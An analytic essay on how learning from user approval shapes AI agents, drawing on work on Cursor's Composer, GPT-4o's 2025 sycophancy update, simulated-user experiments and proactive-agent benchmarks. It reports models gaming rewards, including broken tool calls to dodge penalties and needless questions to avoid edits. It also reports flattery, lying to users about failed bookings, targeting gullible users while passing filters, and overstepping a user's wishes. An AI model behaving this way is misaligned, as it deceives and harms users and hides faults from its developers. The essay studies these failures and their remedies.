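Composer is Cursor's coding agent. A user describes a change, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor trains it on users' responses. Composer learns mainly in simulated coding environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. Cursor therefore also releases a version to users, turns billions of tokens of their interactions into rewards, updates the model and checks it for regressions. The whole process takes about five hours, so nearly all the data are on-policy.

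Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because those calls never earned a negative reward.

A simplified agent shows how this can happen even though no broken call ever earns a positive reward either. Suppose the agent makes a valid attempt with probability $q = \sigma(\theta)$ and otherwise emits a broken call. A valid attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and earns 1 for success or −1 for failure. If the developer discards the broken calls, the policy gradient changes $\theta$ on average in proportion to

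$$q(1-q)(2p-1).$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. Failures make valid attempts less likely, and the only alternative becomes more likely. If each broken call instead earns −1, that adds $q(1-q)$ to the average, for a total of

$$2p\,q(1-q).$$

The total is positive for any task the agent has some chance of completing. Cursor's fix was to include broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but the same thing can happen without intent.

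Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it could avoid being penalised for bad code by not writing any. This was harder to recognise as a fault because asking is often right when a request is ambiguous. But the reward function never discouraged further questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it, but hasn't published the new formula.

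Cursor Tab's example reward also gives zero for doing nothing, and there it makes sense because nobody has asked for a suggestion. A Composer user has asked for a change. Suppose a kept edit earns $1-t$, a rejected edit earns $-t$, and a question costs $c$. Editing is then better than asking if

$$p > t - c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the user keeps the edit. With $t = 0.5$ and free questions, the agent edits only if that chance is above 50%. A cost of 0.2 lowers the threshold to 30%. If the cost is too high, the agent will guess when it should ask. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests for both kinds of mistake, one with ambiguous requests and one with questions that the agent should answer without editing any code.

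In live tests of Composer 1.5, real-time training made edits stay in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no baselines or margins of error for them.

Avoiding risky edits could also improve the first two figures. Suppose users make 60 easy requests and 40 risky ones, and keep 90% of the easy edits and 50% of the risky ones. If the agent attempts everything, users keep 74 of 100 edits. If it asks a question on 20 of the risky requests and never makes those edits, users keep 64 of 80. The share kept rises from 74% to 80%, but users get ten fewer useful edits. Cursor corrected this behaviour, so it may not have affected the results, but reporting the number of edits as well would show whether it did.

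### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April 2025 update made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

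A weighted sum shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

$$\text{honest: } 0.8 - 0.2w \qquad\qquad \text{flattering: } 0.5 + 0.4w.$$

The flattering reply beats the honest one only if $w$ is above 0.5. Three changes that each shifted 20% of the weight to signals like this would together favour flattery, although none would alone. This fits OpenAI's observation that each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

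OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. That test relied partly on thumbs ratings, so a model trained to earn a thumbs-up was likely to do well on it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

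The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. It had said in an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

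It is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

There is independent evidence that approval can lead to flattery in this way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training increases agreement with false beliefs when the replies that agree are overrepresented among those with high rewards. Take a simplified case in which every agreeing reply scores $\Delta$ more than every correcting one. If a model agrees with a false belief with probability $a$ before training, its odds of agreeing afterwards are

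$$\frac{a}{1-a}\,e^{\Delta/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With $a = 0.2$, $\Delta = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the probability of agreeing rises from 20% to 40%. Halving the penalty raises it to 65%.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the others.

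Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its original level. In the simplified case, the penalty would be $\Delta$. This requires reliably detecting such agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief. They didn't test their version, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

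### A booking agent that hid its failures

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model would learn from users whose approval is easy to win by harmful means. They built four simulated settings with about 128,000 starting situations.

| Setting | Situation | Behaviour that training produced |
|---|---|---|
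| Therapy talk | A user wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | The model encourages it |
| Booking | A user wants tickets, but the booking tool returns an error | The model lies about the booking, changes the subject or discourages the trip |
| Advice on actions | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The model leaves out the risks, and more users try it |
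| Political questions | A user's question reveals an opinion | The model agrees strongly, even with extreme views |

The booking setting most closely resembles one in which an agent proposes actions. Users see the agent's messages but not its tool calls, so they approve when it falsely confirms a booking and tend to disapprove when it honestly reports an error.

In each round of training, Williams and colleagues had the current model talk to simulated users, while another language model, playing those users, rated its replies from 1 to 10. They labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the model on these labels with KTO, and used the new version in the next round. The original model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had been safety-trained and showed almost none of the harmful behaviours except in some advice conversations, but these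 behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed them too.

Most real users probably wouldn't reward encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which only some users gave approval so easily. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful habits, while behaving properly with everyone else.

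Such targeting hardly shows up in averages. If harmful replies raised approval among the vulnerable 2% of users from 30% to 90%, average approval across all users would rise by only 1.2 percentage points. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

In the main experiment, the easily influenced users had descriptions that made them sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In a population where half the users were easily influenced, the model also learned to target them when the only visible difference was an arbitrary one, their favourite colour. This took slightly less training than with the descriptions, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made the model behave more cautiously.

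Standard tests largely failed to detect the problem. Scores on public sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often didn't change after training, and when 2% of users were easily influenced, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Language models judging conversations like those used in training detected open encouragement of harm, but were much less reliable at detecting the subtler behaviour in the booking and advice settings.

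Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was to mix safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the benchmark scores, so a developer could have concluded that the model had become safer.

The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to check each conversation for harm and remove harmful ones from the positive examples. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, including a more detailed set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed this behavior, so training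 reinforced it, as happened with the Blocker in Road Runner.

These experiments show that targeting can arise, but they don't measure how often it would happen with real users. The researchers chose what pleased the simulated users, and some of the situations were unrealistic. For instance, the booking tool always failed, and users who took harmful advice had a good experience and then gave higher ratings.

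### Do real users make hacking harder?

A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but Jackson and colleagues at Cursor argue that real users who are trying to get something done are less forgiving, so each attempted hack serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model, but in reward hacking the reward fails to capture what users want.

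Simulated training has this problem too. While training Composer 2 in simulated environments, Cursor found that the model began to write long chains of reasoning into code comments or to use only the terminal. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one type, the model has to rebuild a feature removed from a program, and the program's tests supply the reward. Cursor reports unexpected reward hacking there as well.

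Composer's two problems with real users are weak support for the argument, though. Users may well have disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so users' reactions to them never affected the reward. When Composer asked a question instead of editing, users had no edit to reject. Cursor found that problem by monitoring how often the agent edited code, which it could also have done in a simulation.

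*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes two versions of a chat model that Meta trained using a reward model for "love" reactions. Meta combined this reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and weighted it differently in each version. In a live test, users gave more approval to the version that had learned to exploit the "love" reward.

| Weight of the "love" reward | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
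|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a love reaction, because people often react that way at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes repeated its farewell turn after turn. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, whereas Composer, whose reward had a different flaw, learned to ask too many.

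The extra reactions weren't necessarily a response to the farewells, since the replies had also become more cheerful. They also came from few people. Users reacted with love to only about one message in a thousand, so a 28% rise means 280 more reactions per million messages. The live test didn't reveal the hack, because it measured success the same way the reward did. The researchers found the hack by reading replies and counting words, and avoided the repeated farewells by reducing the weight.

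Experiments with people help explain why approval can fail to show that an agent isn't serving the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants read an AI's response to a conflict described in writing. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either affirmed their actions or didn't.

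In the live conversations, people who talked to the affirming model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. With written responses, the effects were 62% and 28%. Participants in both experiments still rated the affirming responses about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. A reward based on their ratings would have favoured the affirming model, even though it made them less willing to repair the relationship.

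Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern among users of Anthropic's Claude. They used an automated classifier to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting every message to a partner. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

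Ratings depended on whether users noticed the harm. They were well below average in conversations showing that users had acted on the AI's words or adopted its value judgments in a way that didn't reflect their own values, and these conversations often contained signs of regret. Ratings were above average where users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held them. The comparison can't show how the same people would have rated a different reply, so it doesn't establish that the risky replies caused the higher ratings.

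Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model doesn't have to copy this bias. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and had a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness choose the best. Its choices neither raised nor lowered the rate of harmful replies by much. Training that includes other goals may therefore offset part of the bias in raw ratings.

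Cursor's argument is most convincing when users soon discover a failure and their reaction affects the reward. Users quickly notice when code doesn't run, but someone in the middle of a quarrel usually won't soon realize that a comforting reply didn't help them.

### From chat replies to proposed actions

When an agent proposes an action, the user judges a description of something that hasn't happened yet. The agent can raise its acceptance rate by proposing better actions or by making its proposals sound better. For example, it might offer to book the cheapest flight without mentioning a nine-hour layover. The user approves such an offer before knowing its consequences, as can happen with a comforting chat reply.

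Many actions have results that can be checked, which is an advantage over chat replies. Suppose the user accepts the agent's offer to schedule a meeting with John, the calendar tool fails, and the agent reports that the meeting is in the calendar. The user thanks the agent, so the action would be labeled a success if it were labeled immediately. It would be labeled a failure if the label came after a check of the calendar or after the day of the meeting. Cursor applies the same idea when it measures whether edits stay in the code.

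The targeting that Williams and colleagues observed could also occur with proposed actions, since an assistant that reads someone's mail and files has a lot of information about them. It might learn, for example, which users never check what they approve. This risk is plausible, but none of these studies tested for it.

### Three causes with different remedies

*Gaps in the data* produced Composer's broken tool calls. A developer can look for such gaps without new human judgments by checking which kinds of action appear in the logs but not in the training data. An agent that proposes actions could develop the same problem if its developer discarded every proposal that the user ignored. The agent would then receive no penalty for bad proposals that users ignored. RLinf's ten-second limit avoids this gap by counting ignored proposals as rejections.

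Composer learned to ask unneeded questions because its reward didn't penalize it for failing to make an edit. Complete logs wouldn't have solved this, but labelling inaction, as ProactiveBench does, would supply the missing penalty. It is also easier to judge whether the user needed help with an agent like Composer, since the user has already asked for something. The developer can track how many requests end in finished work and apply a small penalty for those that don't.

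*People who approve what harms them* are the hardest cause to deal with. Collecting more of the same labels doesn't help, because the reward model just learns to predict the mistaken approval more accurately. If users approve only because they lack information, as in the booking setting, showing them the tool's error or asking for their verdict later can correct the label. If they like the harmful reply itself, a later verdict helps only if they come to regret it. The ratings of Claude conversations suggest that people who adopt false beliefs often have no such regret.

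In that case the correction has to come from someone other than the user. Shapira and colleagues suspect that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a request also judges the reply, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, the outside annotators in ProactiveBench have one advantage over Cursor's users. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators have another advantage. A model usually has no information about the individual who will judge it, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses, though it can still learn what tends to fool annotators in general.

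## Human verdicts on 2026 agents and what a single label hides

The ProactiveBench labels show which proposals people rejected, but not why. In *HALO* (October 2026), Pei, Wang and colleagues therefore asked people to give a reason for each rejection. They collected verdicts on 8,000 responses from ten models current at the time.

The models worked as assistants to 50 invented people, each with email, calendar, chat, contacts and wallet apps, a database and some text files. Each of the 400 scenarios has four to six events in which one need develops, such as a missing prerequisite for a trip. At a given moment, the agent sees the events so far and can search the person's records any number of times. It then takes one action or none. Annotators confirmed which of four levels each response belonged to. The table applies the levels to John's email.

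| Level | In the example of John's email | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0, observation | Do nothing, perhaps after checking the calendar | 10.5% |
| 1, attention | Tell the user that John wants to meet | 69.2% |
| 2, preparation | Draft a calendar entry | 4.2% |
| 3, execution | Put the meeting in the calendar | 16.1% |

Twenty annotators shared the work, and each response got one verdict. If an annotator rejected a silence, the reason was always "inaction". For a rejected intervention (levels 1 to 3), the annotator separately judged whether it came too early or too late and whether it did too little or too much. Annotators could also flag other faults, such as a claim without evidence.

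### Ten models under human verdicts

The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 72.88% of the time. The counts and F1 scores below are calculated from the published percentages, with 800 responses per model.

| Model | Accepted interventions | Rejected interventions | Accepted silences | Rejected silences | Acceptable | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 401 | 158 | 182 | 59 | 72.9% | 78.7% |
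| Claude Opus 5.5 | 358 | 188 | 200 | 54 | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 500 | 271 | 22 | 7 | 65.3% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 433 | 346 | 20 | 1 | 56.6% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 416 | 353 | 30 | 1 | 55.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 438 | 359 | 3 | 0 | 55.1% | 70.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 400 | 361 | 33 | 6 | 54.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 395 | 385 | 19 | 1 | 51.8% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 244 | 391 | 88 | 77 | 41.5% | 51.0% |
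| GPT-OSS-20B | 215 | 545 | 28 | 12 | 30.4% | 43.6% |

Annotators rejected 47% of all interventions, close to the half rejected for the tuned ProactiveBench agents on a different test. The two best models stayed silent roughly 30% of the time, while most others hardly ever did. Grok 4.7 has a higher F1 score than Claude Opus 5.5 but fewer acceptable responses, because F1 doesn't count Claude's 200 correct silences.

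Of the 3,575 rejections, 2,188 (61.20%) were for acting too early or going too far. The published rates imply that 1,763 were for acting too early and 1,177 for going too far, so 752 were for both.

The 61.20% depends partly on the test's design. Every scenario had to include a moment when intervening would be premature, and the researchers spaced the tested moments evenly across the events. A model that always intervenes will therefore receive many "too early" verdicts. In everyday use, the share could be higher or lower.

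### When more intervention made things worse

Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro faced 623 of the same moments, with the same annotator judging both. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened at 180 more of them. It gained 37 accepted interventions but lost 129 accepted silences, and its share of acceptable responses was 14.77 points lower:

$$\frac{37 - 129}{623} \approx -14.77\%.$$

The relationship was reversed for two Qwen models. At 201 shared moments, Qwen3.8-27B intervened 27.36 points more often than Qwen3.5-9B, and its acceptability was 14.43 points higher. Much of the contrast is explained by how often annotators rejected silence. They rejected 47% of the smaller Qwen model's silences but only 24% of those by Gemini 3.8 Flash, so intervening more had more room to raise the Qwen model's acceptability. The models also differ in ability, so neither comparison isolates the effect of intervening more.

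### Opposite mistakes behind the same "reject"

Training the agent to do less would be a poor response to many of the rejections, including the 218 cases where the annotator rejected the agent's silence, but a developer who saw only the rejections might do it. Even when the annotator approved of the timing, rejected reminders and rejected executions usually needed opposite corrections.

| Well-timed but rejected | Number | Most common fault |
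|---|---|---|
| Reminders and other level 1 responses | 623 | Too little help (52.81%) |
| Executions | 312 | Too much (76.28%) |

A yes-or-no label would treat all 935 responses alike. An agent that learns to avoid reminders with too little detail might go silent or start carrying out tasks without permission, instead of adding the missing detail.

Another model's accepted response often shows how a rejected one could be corrected. For 229 of the 329 reminders that gave too little help, annotators accepted another model's level 1 response at the same moment. In one household scenario, GPT-OSS-20B suggested freeing a stuck panel and gave no usable service contact, while Gemini 3.8 Flash passed on the instruction not to pry and explained how to have someone sent out. For 178 of the 238 excessive executions, annotators had accepted a reminder or preparation by another model. The rejected and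 accepted responses could serve as training pairs for DPO, although Pei and colleagues didn't try this.

Judging the action alone isn't enough either. In a family scenario, the stored authorisation allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator rejected the message as excessive. Both models had looked up the restriction. A reward model that saw the messages without the authorisation would probably score Claude's higher, because it is more informative.

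Some reasons suggest changing what the agent does before it acts. Annotators accepted 59.0% of level 1 responses when the agent had read something in the database or files, and 40.8% when it hadn't. They judged 5.2% of the first group and 15.5% of the second to be "too little help". Comparing responses within the same moments and adjusting for differences between models reduced the acceptance gap to about 9 points. Whatever led the agent to search may explain part of the remaining gap.

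Reasons are also harder to predict than to collect. Pei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 7,600 of the responses to predict the verdict, timing and extent of help, then tested it on the other 400. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the verdict from 48.5% to 56.0%, but annotators accepted 55.3% of all responses, so a judge that accepted everything would do about as well. Accuracy on the extent of help fell from 57.1% to 41.9%, and the share of responses with all three labels correct fell from 33.8% to 22.8%. This was an exploratory experiment with a single pass through the data, so better training might change the result, but it shows that developers can't assume a model trained on richer labels will learn to predict them.

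### One annotator and no tomorrow

The same annotator judged all ten models in a scenario, so no model was rated lower because it had a stricter annotator than the others. Comparisons between areas of life are less reliable. Acceptability ranged from 50.9% for social life to 58.9% for household matters, but that difference might partly reflect which annotators judged which scenarios.

Each response received only one verdict, so nobody can tell how often a second annotator would have disagreed. Reducing several verdicts to a majority vote would have hidden disagreement too. The annotators also had similar backgrounds, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that some borderline responses would be useful to one person and intrusive to another.

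The checks on the scenarios give some reason for concern. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them, and two people reviewed each one for problems with timing, evidence and authority. Both approved 214 scenarios and neither approved 21, so they agreed on 235 out of 400, or 58.8%. Since 74.1% of the individual votes were approvals, chance alone would produce agreement of

$$0.741^2 + 0.259^2 \approx 61.6\%.$$

The reviewers therefore agreed no more often than chance. A third reviewer settled many of the disputes, and the researchers revised 111 scenarios, so the final set should be better than the drafts. Reviewing a scenario is a different task from judging a response, but it involves similar judgments about timing and proportion, which people evidently found difficult.

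HALO also resets the environment after every response, so an unwelcome action can't affect the next one. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) studied such effects by showing 30 people logs of an agent's behaviour over a simulated week. In one log, the user of a language-learning app had told the agent to ask before adding any review session to the calendar. The agent asked once and later added a session without asking. The session fitted the calendar and caused no harm.

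On a five-point scale, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent went from respecting such wishes to overstepping them, but rose by only 1.27 points when it changed the other way. When an agent behaved well, overstepped once and then behaved well again, trust ended at 3.43, down from 4.43 at the start. Participants still rated the last action as appropriate, at 4.71. An accept or reject label on that action would be "accept" and miss the lasting loss of trust. The participants were reading about someone else's assistant, so the effect might differ in size for people using their own.

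Language models that judged agents in the same project were much more forgiving of overstepping. They gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.72 out of 5 for how understandable its behaviour was, although it did exactly as much as the user wanted only 52.4% of the time. Oh and colleagues conclude that these judges rated trust mainly by whether the work was good.

### The same assistant under two simulated users

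Developers often use a language model in place of the user because human verdicts are expensive. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PARE, a simulated phone on which one model plays the user and another plays the assistant. The simulated user must open apps and move through screens as a person would. The assistant watches, reads whatever it needs, and may propose a task. If the simulated user accepts, the assistant carries it out.

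To find out how much the choice of user model mattered, the researchers ran four assistants on 50 scenarios with three user models. The table gives the share of proposals accepted, with the share of tasks completed in brackets.

| Simulated user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 79.8% (45.5%) | 70.7% (37.0%) | 68.0% (35.0%) | 61.6% (20.0%) |
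| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.5% (26.0%) | 34.7% (25.0%) | 32.9% (26.0%) | 23.9% (13.5%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 80.0% (36.5%) | 77.0% (36.5%) | 74.6% (44.5%) | 76.4% (11.5%) |

Acting as the user, GPT-5-mini accepted 79.8% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals, while another copy of Claude accepted 49.5%. The standard instructions told the user model to be extremely strict about accepting proposals but didn't define strictness, so each model could apply a different standard. That may not explain the whole gap, because the user models also navigated the phone differently, which gave the assistant different situations to respond to.

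Some of the proposals that weren't accepted came before the user had enough information to judge them. In their main experiment, with GPT-5-mini as the simulated user, Nathani and colleagues separated outright rejections from cases where the user ignored the proposal and looked for more information. For example, the user might have seen only a shortened notification when the assistant had already read the whole email. The simulated user rejected just 6.4% of proposals by the small model Gemma 3 4B outright but responded to 74.7% by looking for more information, and most of those cases then reached the ten-turn limit. Counting all of these cases as rejections would make Gemma's proposals look worse than the evidence shows, since many never got a final answer.

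### Did the ranking hold?

Nathani and colleagues report that the order of the assistants stayed the same under all three users, but on acceptance this is true only of first and second place. With Qwen as the user, the Qwen assistant moved from fourth to third, though the difference is small enough to be chance. The order by completed tasks was less stable. Gemini 3 Flash came third when GPT-5-mini was the user, tied for first when Claude was the user, and led by eight points when Qwen was the user.

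The researchers also found no sign that models favour themselves, because Claude came first on acceptance whichever model played the user. But Claude could come first every time and still favour itself. Its lead over GPT-5 was 14.8 points when Claude played the user, compared with 9.1 and 3.0 points when the other two models did. The larger lead could have another cause, such as a strict user separating good proposals from mediocre ones more clearly.

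Favouritism can be hard to detect even when researchers introduce it deliberately. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) instructed simulated users to excuse one agent's errors and give it warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks. None of four existing methods for assessing simulated users detected the favouritism, but a new set of measures proposed in the paper did.

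### Training on a stand-in for human judgement

Even a perfectly stable ranking wouldn't make the simulated users interchangeable for training. Suppose one user accepts 80% of offers to schedule John's meeting and 70% of reminders to answer him, while a stricter user accepts 45% and 30%. Both prefer the scheduling offer, so best-of-N sampling would choose it with either user. But the choice of user could still affect whether the agent learns to offer anything at all.

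Nathani and colleagues define a reward of 1 for an accepted proposal, −1 for a rejected one and 0 otherwise, and suggest using it for reinforcement learning. Like Cursor Tab's example reward, it has a built-in threshold, which here is a 50% chance of acceptance. The scheduling offer would earn 0.6 on average with the first user and −0.1 with the second, so an agent would learn to make the offer if trained with the first user and to stay silent if trained with the second. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals in PARE, the averages would be about 0.60 and −0.01 if everything that wasn't accepted counted as a rejection. The developer's choice of user model would then largely determine how often the agent made proposals. Lowering the penalty for rejection could correct for a strict user, but only if the developer knew how often people would accept the same proposals, and PARE has no human verdicts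 to show this.

Other comparisons suggest that simulated users tend to make tasks too easy for agents. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people complete 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the simulated users were more cooperative than people and gave more information at once. GPT-5.1 also rated the quality of the interaction higher than people did.

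An average correction wouldn't suit everyone. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) measured an agent's success on shopping tasks at each level of difficulty, both with simulated users and with people. The average gap between the two was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Training an assistant with an unrealistic simulated user can do little to make real people prefer it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one chat assistant in the same way, changing only the simulated user, and tested them with 283 people. When an ordinary language model played the user, the assistant earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time.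 They preferred the assistant 58% of the time when the simulated user had learned from real users' messages. Language models supplied the rewards in both cases, so the experiment shows the effect of the simulated user's behavior, not its verdicts.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for agents trained with a simulator built from human conversations. These agents did better with all nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. No people took part in that test.

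Training on simulated people can still produce an assistant that real people like. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a proactive assistant on simulated interactions with 1,000 invented people, then adapted it to each user through simple feedback. In a study with 34 participants, people preferred its responses more often and reported more trust as it adapted. Some of the benefit may come from the feedback, which real users provided.

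Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. For training, the check would also have to cover how often people accept the agent's proposals, because two simulated users can produce the same ranking and still train an agent to behave in opposite ways when deciding whether to speak.
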